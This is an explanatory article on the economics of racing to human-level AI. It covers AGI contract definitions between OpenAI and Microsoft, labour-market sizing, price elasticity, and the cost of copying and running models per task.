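# The economic incentive to reach human-level AI first, and what automated labour is worth to its developer

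## What does "free labour" mean, and why would being first matter?

The economic incentive to reach human-level AI first is the extra income a company can expect if it is the first to build AI that can do most human cognitive work. The companies competing to do this are the frontier developers, whose AI models are among the most capable; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People often cite this income to explain why these companies move so fast and spend so much. A developer with such a system could sell its work to other firms or use it in its own business, and either way would have something close to a workforce that draws no wages.

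Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of the first academics to warn about the dangers of AI, told the British radio station LBC around the start of 2026 that AI was changing from a tool into agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Agents with humanlike ability, he said, amount to free labour. A company valuation of a hundred billion dollars was therefore "actually a small bet on having access to that free labor", as Business Insider's *The AI boom is really a race to own the future* quoted him. People close to Anthropic's planned share listing now expect a much higher value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

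"Free" is a loose word, and Yampolskiy himself has made it more precise. He told Business Insider that once a developer has trained a model, copying its capabilities across millions of tasks is "mostly compute, not salaries". The developer would pay no wages for this labour but would still pay for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model. Yampolskiy is describing what investors must be thinking, but he is not an investor himself, and he expects the technology to arrive unusually fast. *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over* (Burleigh, 2025) reported his forecast that AI would take 99% of jobs within five years. The argument about incentives does not depend on that forecast, though, since a large enough prize can attract people even when it is uncertain or some way off.

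### Training, inference and copying

A model is a very long list of numbers, usually called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input (a question, a spreadsheet, a block of code) into an output. To train a model, the developer starts with arbitrary weights, has the model predict the next small piece of some text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over an enormous body of text. In later rounds, the developer sets the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A frontier training run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the developer pays for all of it before the model brings in any revenue.

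Inference means running the finished model to do work. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and a token is a small unit of text, code or image. Every token takes some computation, so the developer keeps paying for as long as customers use the model. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, and compute, for training and inference together, is the company's biggest expense.

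A trained model is a file that an engineer can copy to another data centre, and the copy has every skill that the original has. Human skills cannot be copied this way. A firm that employs one excellent tax accountant and wants a second must find another person with the same years of schooling and pay another salary. The firm also loses the first accountant's skills if that person resigns. A thousand more copies of a model need no further training, but they do need chips to run on, so the amount of work that a developer can supply at any moment depends on how much compute it owns or rents.

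Suppose a firm pays a person $40 to reconcile a month's accounts, and a developer's model can do the same job with $1 of inference. That $1 is the developer's marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Suppose the developer also needs $4 per job to recover the cost of training and give its investors an ordinary return. If no rival has a model that can do the job, the developer might charge $30. The customer saves $10, and $25 of the price is rent, meaning income above what it took to bring the product to market. The developer can collect this rent only because nobody else can match the product.

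Now a second developer finishes an equally good model. Each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls towards $5. It might fall close to $1, because both developers have already spent the training money and any price above marginal cost is better than losing the sale. In that case, neither recovers the training money. The accounts still get done at a small fraction of the old wage, but customers get nearly all of the gain.

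### What counts as human-level

Human-level AI is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a competent person. The term is used here interchangeably with artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The most quoted definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is stricter because it requires systems to outperform people rather than match them, and because it includes physical work. Both definitions are vague about "most", which could mean most occupations, hours worked or pay, and the three could give quite different arrival dates.

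When OpenAI first sought large investments, its whole business plan was to build AGI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in an on-stage interview in 2019 that the company had no idea how it might one day make revenue. It had made investors a soft promise that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. He acknowledged that the audience might laugh, but said he believed it. OpenAI's announcement of Microsoft's investment that July also put AGI ahead of products. The company wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover costs but would mean changing its focus, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money along the way. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces that passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* and traces what became of the arrangement.

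Under the arrangement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, even though Microsoft was paying for the work towards it. According to The Information, this did not trouble Microsoft's executives much in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter, as the trial post *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* shows. Willison points out that two companies whose contract depends on when AGI arrives need a more concrete definition, and they apparently agreed on one in 2023. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under that year's undisclosed agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its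 earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this test supplemented the older one of outperforming humans. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 had a similar target, $92 billion from an investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

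A scientific definition of human-level AI concerns what a system can do, which researchers could in principle test by giving people and the system the same work. A profit test also depends on prices, costs, rivals and customers. If three developers in the bookkeeping example finish equally good models in the same month, all three have systems that outperform bookkeepers, but competition may still keep each developer from ever earning $100 billion. AGI could then have arrived under the charter's definition but not under the contract's. Conversely, a narrow product with a billion subscribers might pass the profit test. The reported phrase "ability to generate" softens that test a little, since OpenAI would not have needed to earn the money first, but someone would have had to forecast the profits, which is hardly easier than judging the AI. The commercial definition is more useful for understanding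 incentives, because it concerns income that a particular company can collect, but it is a poor guide to when machines can do the work.

The clause lasted until October 2025, when the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Once the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights. Each company therefore had a large financial stake in the decision and good reason to want independent verification. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, which the 2019 terms had excluded.

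In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI still described the contractual definition of AGI as unchanged. Two months later they amended the deal again. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and the new payment terms are hard to read any other way.

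AGI may still trigger a payment in another OpenAI deal. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and up to $35 billion later. Before the signing, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that the second part could depend on an AGI milestone or a share listing. GeekWire found that the public filings include the listing and a second milestone whose definition the companies have blacked out. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the hidden milestone is something else. That may be right, but Altman was talking about deals that end when AGI is reached, and his statement doesn't rule out one that pays out at that point.

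### The argument in five premises

The usual explanation of why developers hurry has five parts:

1. The work that human-level AI could do is worth trillions of dollars a year.
2. AI can do that work at low cost.
3. The developer keeps a good share of the value, and customers and suppliers do not take nearly all of it.
4. The first developer to arrive keeps much more than the second.
5. Therefore developers hurry.

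In the bookkeeping example, the first premise is about the $40 wage, the second about the $1 of inference, the third about the $25 of rent, and the fourth about what happens to that $25 once a rival has an equally good model. Any of these four can be false while the others are true. For example, cheap and capable AI could transform the economy but leave its developers with thin margins. The fifth premise is a conclusion, and it needs more than the first four. Hurrying has to improve a developer's chance of being first, and the people in charge have to give the expected income more weight than whatever would hold them back. They may also be hurrying for other reasons, such as prestige, scientific ambition or the fear that somebody less careful will get there before them.

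Wage statistics and studies of which tasks AI could take over help assess the first premise. Mint reads Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, as implying a $40 trillion market, based on an estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work. Assessing the second premise requires the price of a token, the number of tokens a job uses, how often the result is wrong, and what it costs to have a person check it. The best evidence on the third is in company accounts, price trends, and contracts that divide the income, such as the one between OpenAI and Microsoft. Chip makers and cloud companies are also likely to receive a share.

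The fourth premise is harder to test. Researchers can measure how long each developer's best model stayed ahead and what happened to its prices afterwards, but past leads may not show what a future one would be worth. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that each training cycle costs more than the last and gives only a temporary advantage, since cheaper competitors can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But he added that most investors, and most of his colleagues at the lab, were comfortable with this because they thought they were close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. If that works as they hope, a small lead might grow instead of shrinking, and past leads would be a weak guide. Anthropic appears to be making a similar bet. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026),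 a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, takes the company's core business plan to be "closing the loop" and reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Evidence for the fifth premise comes partly from economists' and game theorists' formal models of races, which show under what conditions a bigger prize leads to more haste. It also comes from what developers did when a release date conflicted with a safety concern. Executives' explanations of their own speed deserve less weight, since a company that wants to go fast has a strong incentive to say that its rivals leave it no choice. Conduct can also be ambiguous. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry. A company that believed the fourth premise would behave that way, but so would one that cared little about the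 income and thought that a pause by a single developer would make nobody safer.

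## How much is the work worth that AI could take over?

The pay for all the work that people did in 2025 came to roughly $62 trillion. That is world GDP multiplied by the share of it that went to workers. World GDP, the value of everything the world's economies produced, was $118 trillion, according to the World Bank figure in Mint. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimates the workers' share at 52.6%, as Sodergren, Karkee and colleagues report in *The world of work and the 2030 Agenda*. This share includes wages, benefits in kind, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026). That last part must be estimated, since a shopkeeper's income is partly pay for her hours and partly a return on her shop.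 An earlier ILO report put the workers' share only slightly lower, at 52.3%, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*, which would reduce the total by less than half a trillion dollars.

The $62 trillion includes the pay of farmers, nurses and lorry drivers, whose work is mostly physical. A model that does only cognitive work could take over only part of the work that total pays for. Alvin Wang Graylin, a former technology executive who now researches the economics of AI at Stanford, estimates in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026) that white-collar pay is about $30 trillion a year worldwide, including $9 trillion in the United States. That would be about half of all pay.

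Anthropic's $40 trillion is harder to square with the official figures. It would be almost two thirds of everything the world's workers earn, though most of those workers have informal jobs and many are very poor. This may be because the figure includes more than pay. Anthropic's prospectus refers to the "economic value" of what knowledge workers do, which could include the profit that employers make on their work. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted investors to think of its market as worth $30 trillion. The estimate seems to have risen by a third in two months, so it probably depends a good deal on who counts as a knowledge worker.

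### What an addressable market is

A company about to sell shares usually estimates its total addressable market, which Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) defines as the maximum revenue it could earn. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI, claimed $28.5 trillion in its prospectus this year. Fortune (2026) breaks this down into $370 billion for space, $1.6 trillion for satellite internet and mobile service, and $26.5 trillion for AI, of which $22.7 trillion was "enterprise applications", meaning AI sold to businesses. These figures leave out China and Russia. Graylin points out that the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on all software and information technology, so most of the $22.7 trillion must be wages that SpaceX expects AI to replace. SpaceX may have reasoned differently, but it is hard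 to see where else so much money could come from.

Companies have become bolder in estimating their potential markets, as Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* shows. The data company Snowflake multiplied its number of potential customers by what each might spend on products like its own. Airbnb went further in 2020 and counted everything people spend on stays and experiences, a total of $3.4 trillion. Anthropic counted the value of the work itself. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, justified this approach to Fortune by arguing that if a model does a job from beginning to end, its market is essentially the labour market for that job.

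An addressable market is not a sales forecast, because it doesn't account for prices, competitors or timing. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint. Twice that amount, for a full year, is less than 0.1% of the $40 trillion a year at which Anthropic values knowledge work. The prospectus also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative impact of $22.5 trillion on the world economy by 2031. Anthropic thinks this estimate may be too low, but it covers several years and is still only a little more than half of Anthropic's figure for one year of knowledge work.

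### From the pool to one developer's revenue

Call the wage pool W. Let a be the share of the work, weighted by pay, that AI does, and let p be the price of the AI's work as a fraction of the wage it replaces. If customers buy the same amount of work as before, they spend

W × a × p

on AI, and a developer with market share s receives

W × a × p × s.

If W is $40 trillion, Anthropic's figure, and AI does 10% of the work at 20% of the old wage, customers would pay $800 billion a year for work that used to cost $4 trillion. A developer with half the sales would receive $400 billion a year.

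The developer's $400 billion would be several times the revenue of any AI developer today, and 1% of the $40 trillion pool. People would still receive $36 trillion for the work that AI does not do, customers would save $3.2 trillion, and the developer's rivals would together receive another $400 billion. The developer would still have to pay for its compute out of its revenue.

The developer in the example would receive $400 billion only if everything customers spend on AI work reached it. Customers often pay a software company or a consultancy, which buys tokens from the developer and keeps the difference. Andrew Peterson, an economist at the University of Poitiers, therefore includes a separate factor for the share of customers' spending that reaches model providers (*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, 2026). If that share were half, the developer would receive $200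 billion.

Peterson also calculates what OpenAI and Anthropic would need to earn to justify the prices that investors paid for their shares in the spring of 2026. Ten years on, the two together would need revenue of $733 billion a year on favourable financial assumptions and $2.79 trillion on stricter ones. The $800 billion of AI spending in the example just clears the lower figure, provided that the two companies take all of it. To reach the higher one at the same price, AI would have to do about 35% of all knowledge work instead of 10%. (This ignores growth in the wage pool over the ten years, which would help them.)

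### What happens when the work gets cheaper

The formula assumes that customers would buy the same amount of work at a fifth of the price. That is about right for some work. A company needs its accounts reconciled once a month, however little it costs. But there is other work that many people want done and cannot afford.

Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, written here as e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, a fall in price from the full wage to a fraction p of it multiplies the amount of work that customers buy by p^(−e). Each piece of work costs p times what it did, so total spending becomes

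p × p^(−e) = p^(1−e)

times the old wage bill. At p = 0.2, for the work that used to cost $4 trillion, this gives:

| Elasticity e | Amount of work bought (before = 1) | Spending as a multiple of the old wage bill | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | $0.8 trillion |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.45 | $1.8 trillion |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | $4 trillion |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 2.24 | $8.9 trillion |

So the answer can vary elevenfold even if what the AI can do and what it costs stay the same. The elasticity also determines whether further price cuts help developers as a group. If p falls from 0.2 to 0.05, spending halves when e is 0.5 and doubles when e is 1.5. Profit doesn't necessarily double with revenue, because at e = 1.5 customers buy eight times as much work, and developers need the compute to do it.

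The limited evidence suggests an elasticity in the middle of the table or somewhat above it, towards the lower elasticities. It comes mostly from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary short-run estimate of just above one, based on comparing sellers that offer the same open model at different prices. A seller that cuts its price takes some of its extra business from other sellers of the same model, so the elasticity for the whole market should be lower than this estimate. The paper concludes that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises because the resource has become cheaper to use.

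*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes demand as inelastic overall (e is below one). It also reports some signs of a Jevons paradox, because people used very cheap, fast models for many more tasks and consumed more tokens in total. But token use rises as prices fall whenever e is above zero, while a developer's revenue rises only if e is above one. Peterson gives the example of the cloud platform Vercel, whose customers used nearly twice as many OpenAI tokens in July 2026 as in June. At published prices, July's tokens were worth only about 15% more.

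All of these elasticities are for tokens over weeks or months, but the value of automated labour depends on how demand for finished work responds to price over years. Nobody has yet measured that response, and it could be very different. A law firm that hardly reacts to a lower token price this quarter might reorganise itself around cheap drafting by 2029. In a later article under the same main title, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold while use has grown enormously, but better models and growing familiarity must account for some of that growth.

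### How much of the work AI can do

The share a is just as uncertain, and tests of AI models do not measure it directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon is a good way to follow progress, but it cannot be converted into a share of the wage pool. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have results that are easy to score, and few customers would pay for work that is wrong half the time. The horizon also does not measure how much of the world's pay goes to tasks of a given length. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a commercial test, since it gives AI agents real freelance projects and has people judge whether a client would accept the results. But freelance projects are unusually self-contained, because the client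 has already written down what is wanted and collected the files, which is a good part of the job in an ordinary office.

Even an accurate count of the tasks that AI can do would be a poor guide to a, because one task that it can't do may limit the value of automating the rest. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer nine hours to draft and one hour to negotiate, at $100 an hour, for a total of $1,000. An AI drafts it for $180, a fifth of the old drafting cost. If the lawyer can negotiate without checking the draft, the contract now costs $280. If she first needs four hours to check it, the total is $680, and more than half of the saving is gone.

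The negotiation also limits how many contracts a lawyer can finish. In a 40-hour week, she used to finish four. If AI does all the drafting and she doesn't have to check it, she can finish 40, but beyond that more AI drafting is worth nothing without another negotiator. Negotiators can then charge more. Graylin refers to a related effect, Baumol's cost disease, in which work that is hard to automate becomes more expensive compared with everything else. His example is a string quartet, which still needs four musicians for 40 minutes, as it did in 1800.

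When an AI can also negotiate, the limit of 40 contracts disappears. Going from automating 90% of a job to automating all of it could therefore be worth more than many of the earlier steps. This helps explain why developers care so much about reaching human level when systems that fall a little short are already useful. It also means today's sales may be a bad guide to what a complete substitute would earn.

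Some evidence suggests that human checking matters this much. Graylin and two co-authors used interviews to study AI projects at 51 companies. The median productivity gain was 71% where the AI worked on its own and passed only the difficult cases to a person, and 30% where a person had to approve its work. Firms presumably let AI work on its own in the jobs where mistakes matter least, so oversight may not explain the whole difference.

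Firms also have to pay upfront to automate. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes a workshop where economists concluded that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions about whether to automate. In the bookkeeping example, an AI that charges $8 for a $40 job saves the customer $32 each time. If it costs $64,000 to connect the AI to the firm's records, test it and train the staff, the firm breaks even after 2,000 jobs. A large accounting practice does that many in months, but a café with twelve reconciliations a year would never recover the cost on its own. A software company could build the connection once and sell it to thousands of cafés, but it would take part of the savings.

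### Uneven and even abilities

Researchers call current AI jagged because it is much better than people at some things and worse at others. The wage pool also depends on which of AI's abilities improve, because AI can raise the pay of people who work with it as well as replace them. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School, model this formally in *The Turing Valley* (2026).

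In one model, every problem has a difficulty in two dimensions, and whoever solves it needs enough knowledge in both. The AI knows more than people in one dimension and less in the other. Machines are plentiful and human time is scarce. In the simplest arrangement, machines attempt the problems and ask a person for help when they get stuck. The person's pay is proportional to the chance that a stuck machine gets useful help.

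In a made-up example, difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each of two independent dimensions. The AI can handle problems up to 0.9 in its strong dimension and 0.4 in its weak one, while people can handle 0.5 and 0.8 in those same dimensions. Alone, the AI solves 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of problems. If the two can combine partial solutions, so that each covers what the other lacks, they solve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Adding a person therefore solves 56% of the problems that the AI could not solve alone (36 of every 64).

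- If the AI's strong dimension improves from 0.9 to 1.0, it solves 40% alone and the pair solves 80%. The person now rescues 40 of 60, or 67%, and pay rises.
- If its weak dimension improves from 0.4 to 0.6, it solves 54% alone and the pair still solves 72%. The person rescues 18 of 46, or 39%, and pay falls.

In the first case, the AI stops bringing the person problems they were no help with anyway, while in the second it stops bringing them the problems they did help with.

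The result can reverse when a person and an AI cannot combine partial solutions, so the helper has to solve the whole problem to be of any use. Improving the AI in its weak dimension then raises pay, provided the AI is far enough ahead of people in its strong one. People could not have solved many of the problems that the improved AI can now solve, so the improvement mostly adds to what the pair can do. The best AI for workers is therefore either deliberately jagged or good at everything, depending on how people and AI communicate. Ide and Talamàs say that existing studies of human and AI teams mostly don't distinguish the two situations, so it's unclear which describes real offices.

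This model has no developer, but someone rents out the machines, and competition sets the rent at what a machine can produce alone. In the example, the rent rises from 0.36 to 0.40 when the AI's strong dimension improves and from 0.36 to 0.54 when its weak one does. The second improvement is larger, but it still raises the rent more than twice as much per unit of improvement. A business that earns money from machine time would therefore want to remove the AI's weaknesses, whether or not this was good for wages.

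### Is the wage pool too small or too large a measure?

The wage pool leaves out work that nobody pays for today. Hardly any tenant hires a lawyer to read a lease, because a lawyer costs too much, but many would pay a few dollars for an AI to do it. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its prospectus, where it describes its near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers more productive and so expanding the value of their work. Some work is also worth far more than the worker is paid. The salaries of the chemists who discover a successful drug are a small part of what the drug earns, and an AI developer might negotiate a royalty on the drug instead of selling tokens to the chemists.

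Graylin thinks the $40 trillion pool greatly overstates the prize. If AI lets bakeries make ten times as much bread, he argues, competition will push the price of a $4 loaf towards $0.40, and buyers will get the benefit. The same would happen to legal advice and bookkeeping, so the pool would shrink as AI took over the work. He adds that demand for anything eventually levels off, however cheap it becomes. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff reduces spending at other firms.

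Economists' forecasts give his side some support. In the worked example, AI does only a tenth of knowledge work, yet customers save $3.2 trillion a year, about 2.7% of world GDP. That is already near the top of the range of estimates Graylin cites for how much AI will raise productivity: at most 0.66% over ten years from Daron Acemoglu, about 1.5% from Goldman Sachs, and roughly 3% in the most optimistic forecast he knows of. But Acemoglu's estimate dates from 2024, and none of these estimates is for AI that can do most cognitive work. Graylin also cites a survey about what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year until 2050, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Growth at those rates would create a great deal of wealth over 25 years, but not a sudden windfall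 of tens of trillions of dollars.

The bread example works only if there is more than one bakery. A developer without rivals could keep its price fairly close to the wage, as in the bookkeeping example, and for as long as that lasted the pool would be a much better guide to its income. Graylin's deflation scenario and the scenario of a windfall for developers start from the same very large amount of work and differ mainly in how soon a second seller appears. After that, how low the price could go depends on what the work costs to supply, and wages for the same work could not stay far above the cost of the compute that does it.

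## How close to free is automated labour?

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training has the chips to run an enormous number of copies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He used it to argue that AI with merely human abilities could be dangerous through sheer numbers, but it is also the simplest reason to think that automated labour would be nearly free.

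### The copying argument

Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. If training took C operations and a copy needs r operations for each second of work, then the compute that went into training could instead run copies for

copy-years = C ÷ (r × seconds in a year).

Karnofsky assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years (he rounds it to 300 million). It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year each, which by his count is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google.

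Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much compute human-level AI might need, partly by comparison with the brain. For r, the number of operations a second needed to run one copy, he used a tenth of the report's central estimate. The answer depends heavily on this number. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain. With the same training compute, a model that needed 10^16 would supply 3.2 million copy-years, and one that needed 10^18 would supply 32,000.

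An estimate closer to how current models work uses the compute needed per token. The figures are illustrative, since developers rarely publish the real ones. Suppose training took 5 × 10^26 operations and generating each token takes 4 × 10^11, roughly what a model needs if it uses 200 billion weights per token. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second for 2,000 hours, about a full-time working year, produces 720 million tokens and uses 2.9 × 10^20 operations. The amount of compute used for training would therefore be enough for about 1.7 million worker-years.

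On the same 2,000-hour year, Karnofsky's assumptions would give 1.4 billion worker-years. Almost all of the difference comes from the training run, which is 2,000 times smaller in the second version, while a running copy needs fairly similar compute in both. A worker-year here is just a year of writing tokens at that speed. In that time a model might do far more than a person or nothing useful, depending on how good it is.

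Both sums also assume that every operation goes into useful output. In practice, an agent reads much more than it writes. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) puts output at only 2.5% to 3.6% of all tokens for agents that fix software bugs. Most of the rest is text that the agent has already seen and sends back to the model at every step. Developers store the results of processing this text, which is called caching, so rereading it takes little computation, though it uses memory. But the agent also reads between one and two new tokens for each one it writes, and the model has to process those in full.

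Chips also stand idle when customers are asleep, because a developer needs enough of them for the busiest hour. And AI agents still fail about one attempt in three on structured benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If reading multiplies the compute by 2.5, chips are busy half the time and a third of attempts fail, the 1.7 million worker-years shrink to about 230,000, which is still a very large workforce for one company.

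Memory may limit the number of agents more than arithmetic does, since a chip has to hold both the model's weights and the text that each agent is working on. Jason Li of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions on efficient open models, according to the institute's *Economic impact of AI*. These estimates cover all the world's AI chips, so any one developer could run only a fraction of those agents.

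The training chips may also be unavailable for running copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* finds it odd to assume that a developer trying to keep improving its AI would hand its training cluster over to millions of copies. The article adds that profits on inference have to pay for training and experiments. The copying argument is right that a developer could expand its automated workforce, but it treats chips, the most expensive input, as left over from training.

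### The price of a token and the price of a task

OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens of new input to its GPT-6 Sol model, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output, according to *PCF All The Way Down* (2026). At those prices, the 720 million tokens that a copy writes in a year would cost $7,200, or $3.60 an hour. Output was about half of the bill in the software-repair study, so reading might bring the total to around $7 an hour. (That study used another model's prices, so this is rough.)

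An hourly rate is a poor guide to the price of a finished job because models use very different numbers of tokens. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) priced agents that answer questions about data. The same work cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with the Chinese model GLM, a ratio of more than 150. Part of the gap comes from how the models behaved, and a low cost may only mean that a model did little work. Models that investigated before answering cost $1.97 per task on average, while those that answered prematurely cost $0.18 and those that stopped early cost $0.15.

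Researchers also disagree about how fast prices are falling. The largest recent estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought*. Emberson and Roodman (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats one of their examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question.

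Costs fall more slowly for older abilities. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports from the same study that costs fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Even at the slower rate, the work becomes nearly five times cheaper each year.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. It calculates cost by multiplying the tokens each model used on the benchmark by their price, and counts only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. It attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

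Louis Yiven Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates how fast the posted price of a token has fallen across all the models on sale, after adjusting for their ability. If a developer sells a model for $10 per million tokens and then releases a much better one at the same price, no posted price has changed, but customers get more ability for their money. Zhu built a scale of ability from thousands of benchmark scores and estimated what customers pay for each step up it. On this measure, prices fell by about 40% a year, compared with only 7% when tracking each model's own price.

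| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Posted token price, adjusted for ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7-fold |

Most of the disagreement comes from assuming different buyers. A firm that needs a fixed level of ability can switch to the cheapest model that reaches it, and Emberson and Roodman track the price that firm would pay. Zhu's index gives every model on sale equal weight, including expensive ones that few people would choose for an easy job. The estimates also cover different periods, and prices have fallen less in recent months. Zhu found no clear fall between January and July 2026. His estimate also depends on how ability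 is measured. When he excludes six benchmarks that models may have seen in training, the yearly fall is between 29% and 32%, depending on how he treats errors in the ability scale.

We can't tell from Zhu's data whether completing a task became cheaper. He had only one count of the tokens each model uses per task, taken in summer 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. All of his estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in the cost per task, and he has withdrawn the per-task result he reported in his first version. This doesn't contradict Epoch's finding, because his task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models that define Epoch's cheapest route.

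Emberson and Roodman's figure seems the best guide to how the price of an ability changes after it first appears, at least for work that resembles an exam. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* rightly points out that the cost of answering a multiple-choice question doesn't cover everything AI can do. The figure is a worse guide to what the newest ability costs at first. Gundlach and colleagues found that running frontier models on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The first human-level system might therefore be quite expensive to run, then quickly become cheap. If the price fell fivefold a year, a job that initially cost $100 would cost $4 two years later.

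### What an accepted task costs

Inference is already cheap compared with wages on the tasks that AI can manage. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. This share has not risen as models improved, so bills are growing because the tasks are longer. But the estimate covers only successful attempts. At a 50% success rate, a customer pays for two attempts per success on average, which raises the cost to about 6% of a person's if failures cost as much as successes.

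That is still very little. The larger expense is often finding out which attempts succeeded. Let c be the cost of inference per attempt, v the cost of having a person check the result, and q the chance that the result is acceptable. If the checker catches every bad result and the agent keeps trying until it produces a good one, it needs 1/q attempts on average, so each accepted task costs

(c + v) ÷ q.

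Suppose a person paid $50 an hour does a job in two hours, for $100. An agent attempting the same job reads 200,000 new tokens and 4 million cached ones, and writes 120,000. At GPT-6 Sol's list prices, that costs $0.40 + $0.80 + $1.20 = $2.40, leaving out the small charge for storing text in the cache. A person then spends 15 minutes checking the result, which costs $12.50. If two thirds of the results are good enough, each accepted one takes 1.5 attempts on average and costs ($2.40 + $12.50) × 1.5 = $22.35, of which only $3.60 is inference.

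| Case | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|
| As above | $22.35 |
| Tokens become 13 times cheaper | $19.03 |
| 95% of results are acceptable | $15.68 |
| Checking takes an hour | $78.60 |
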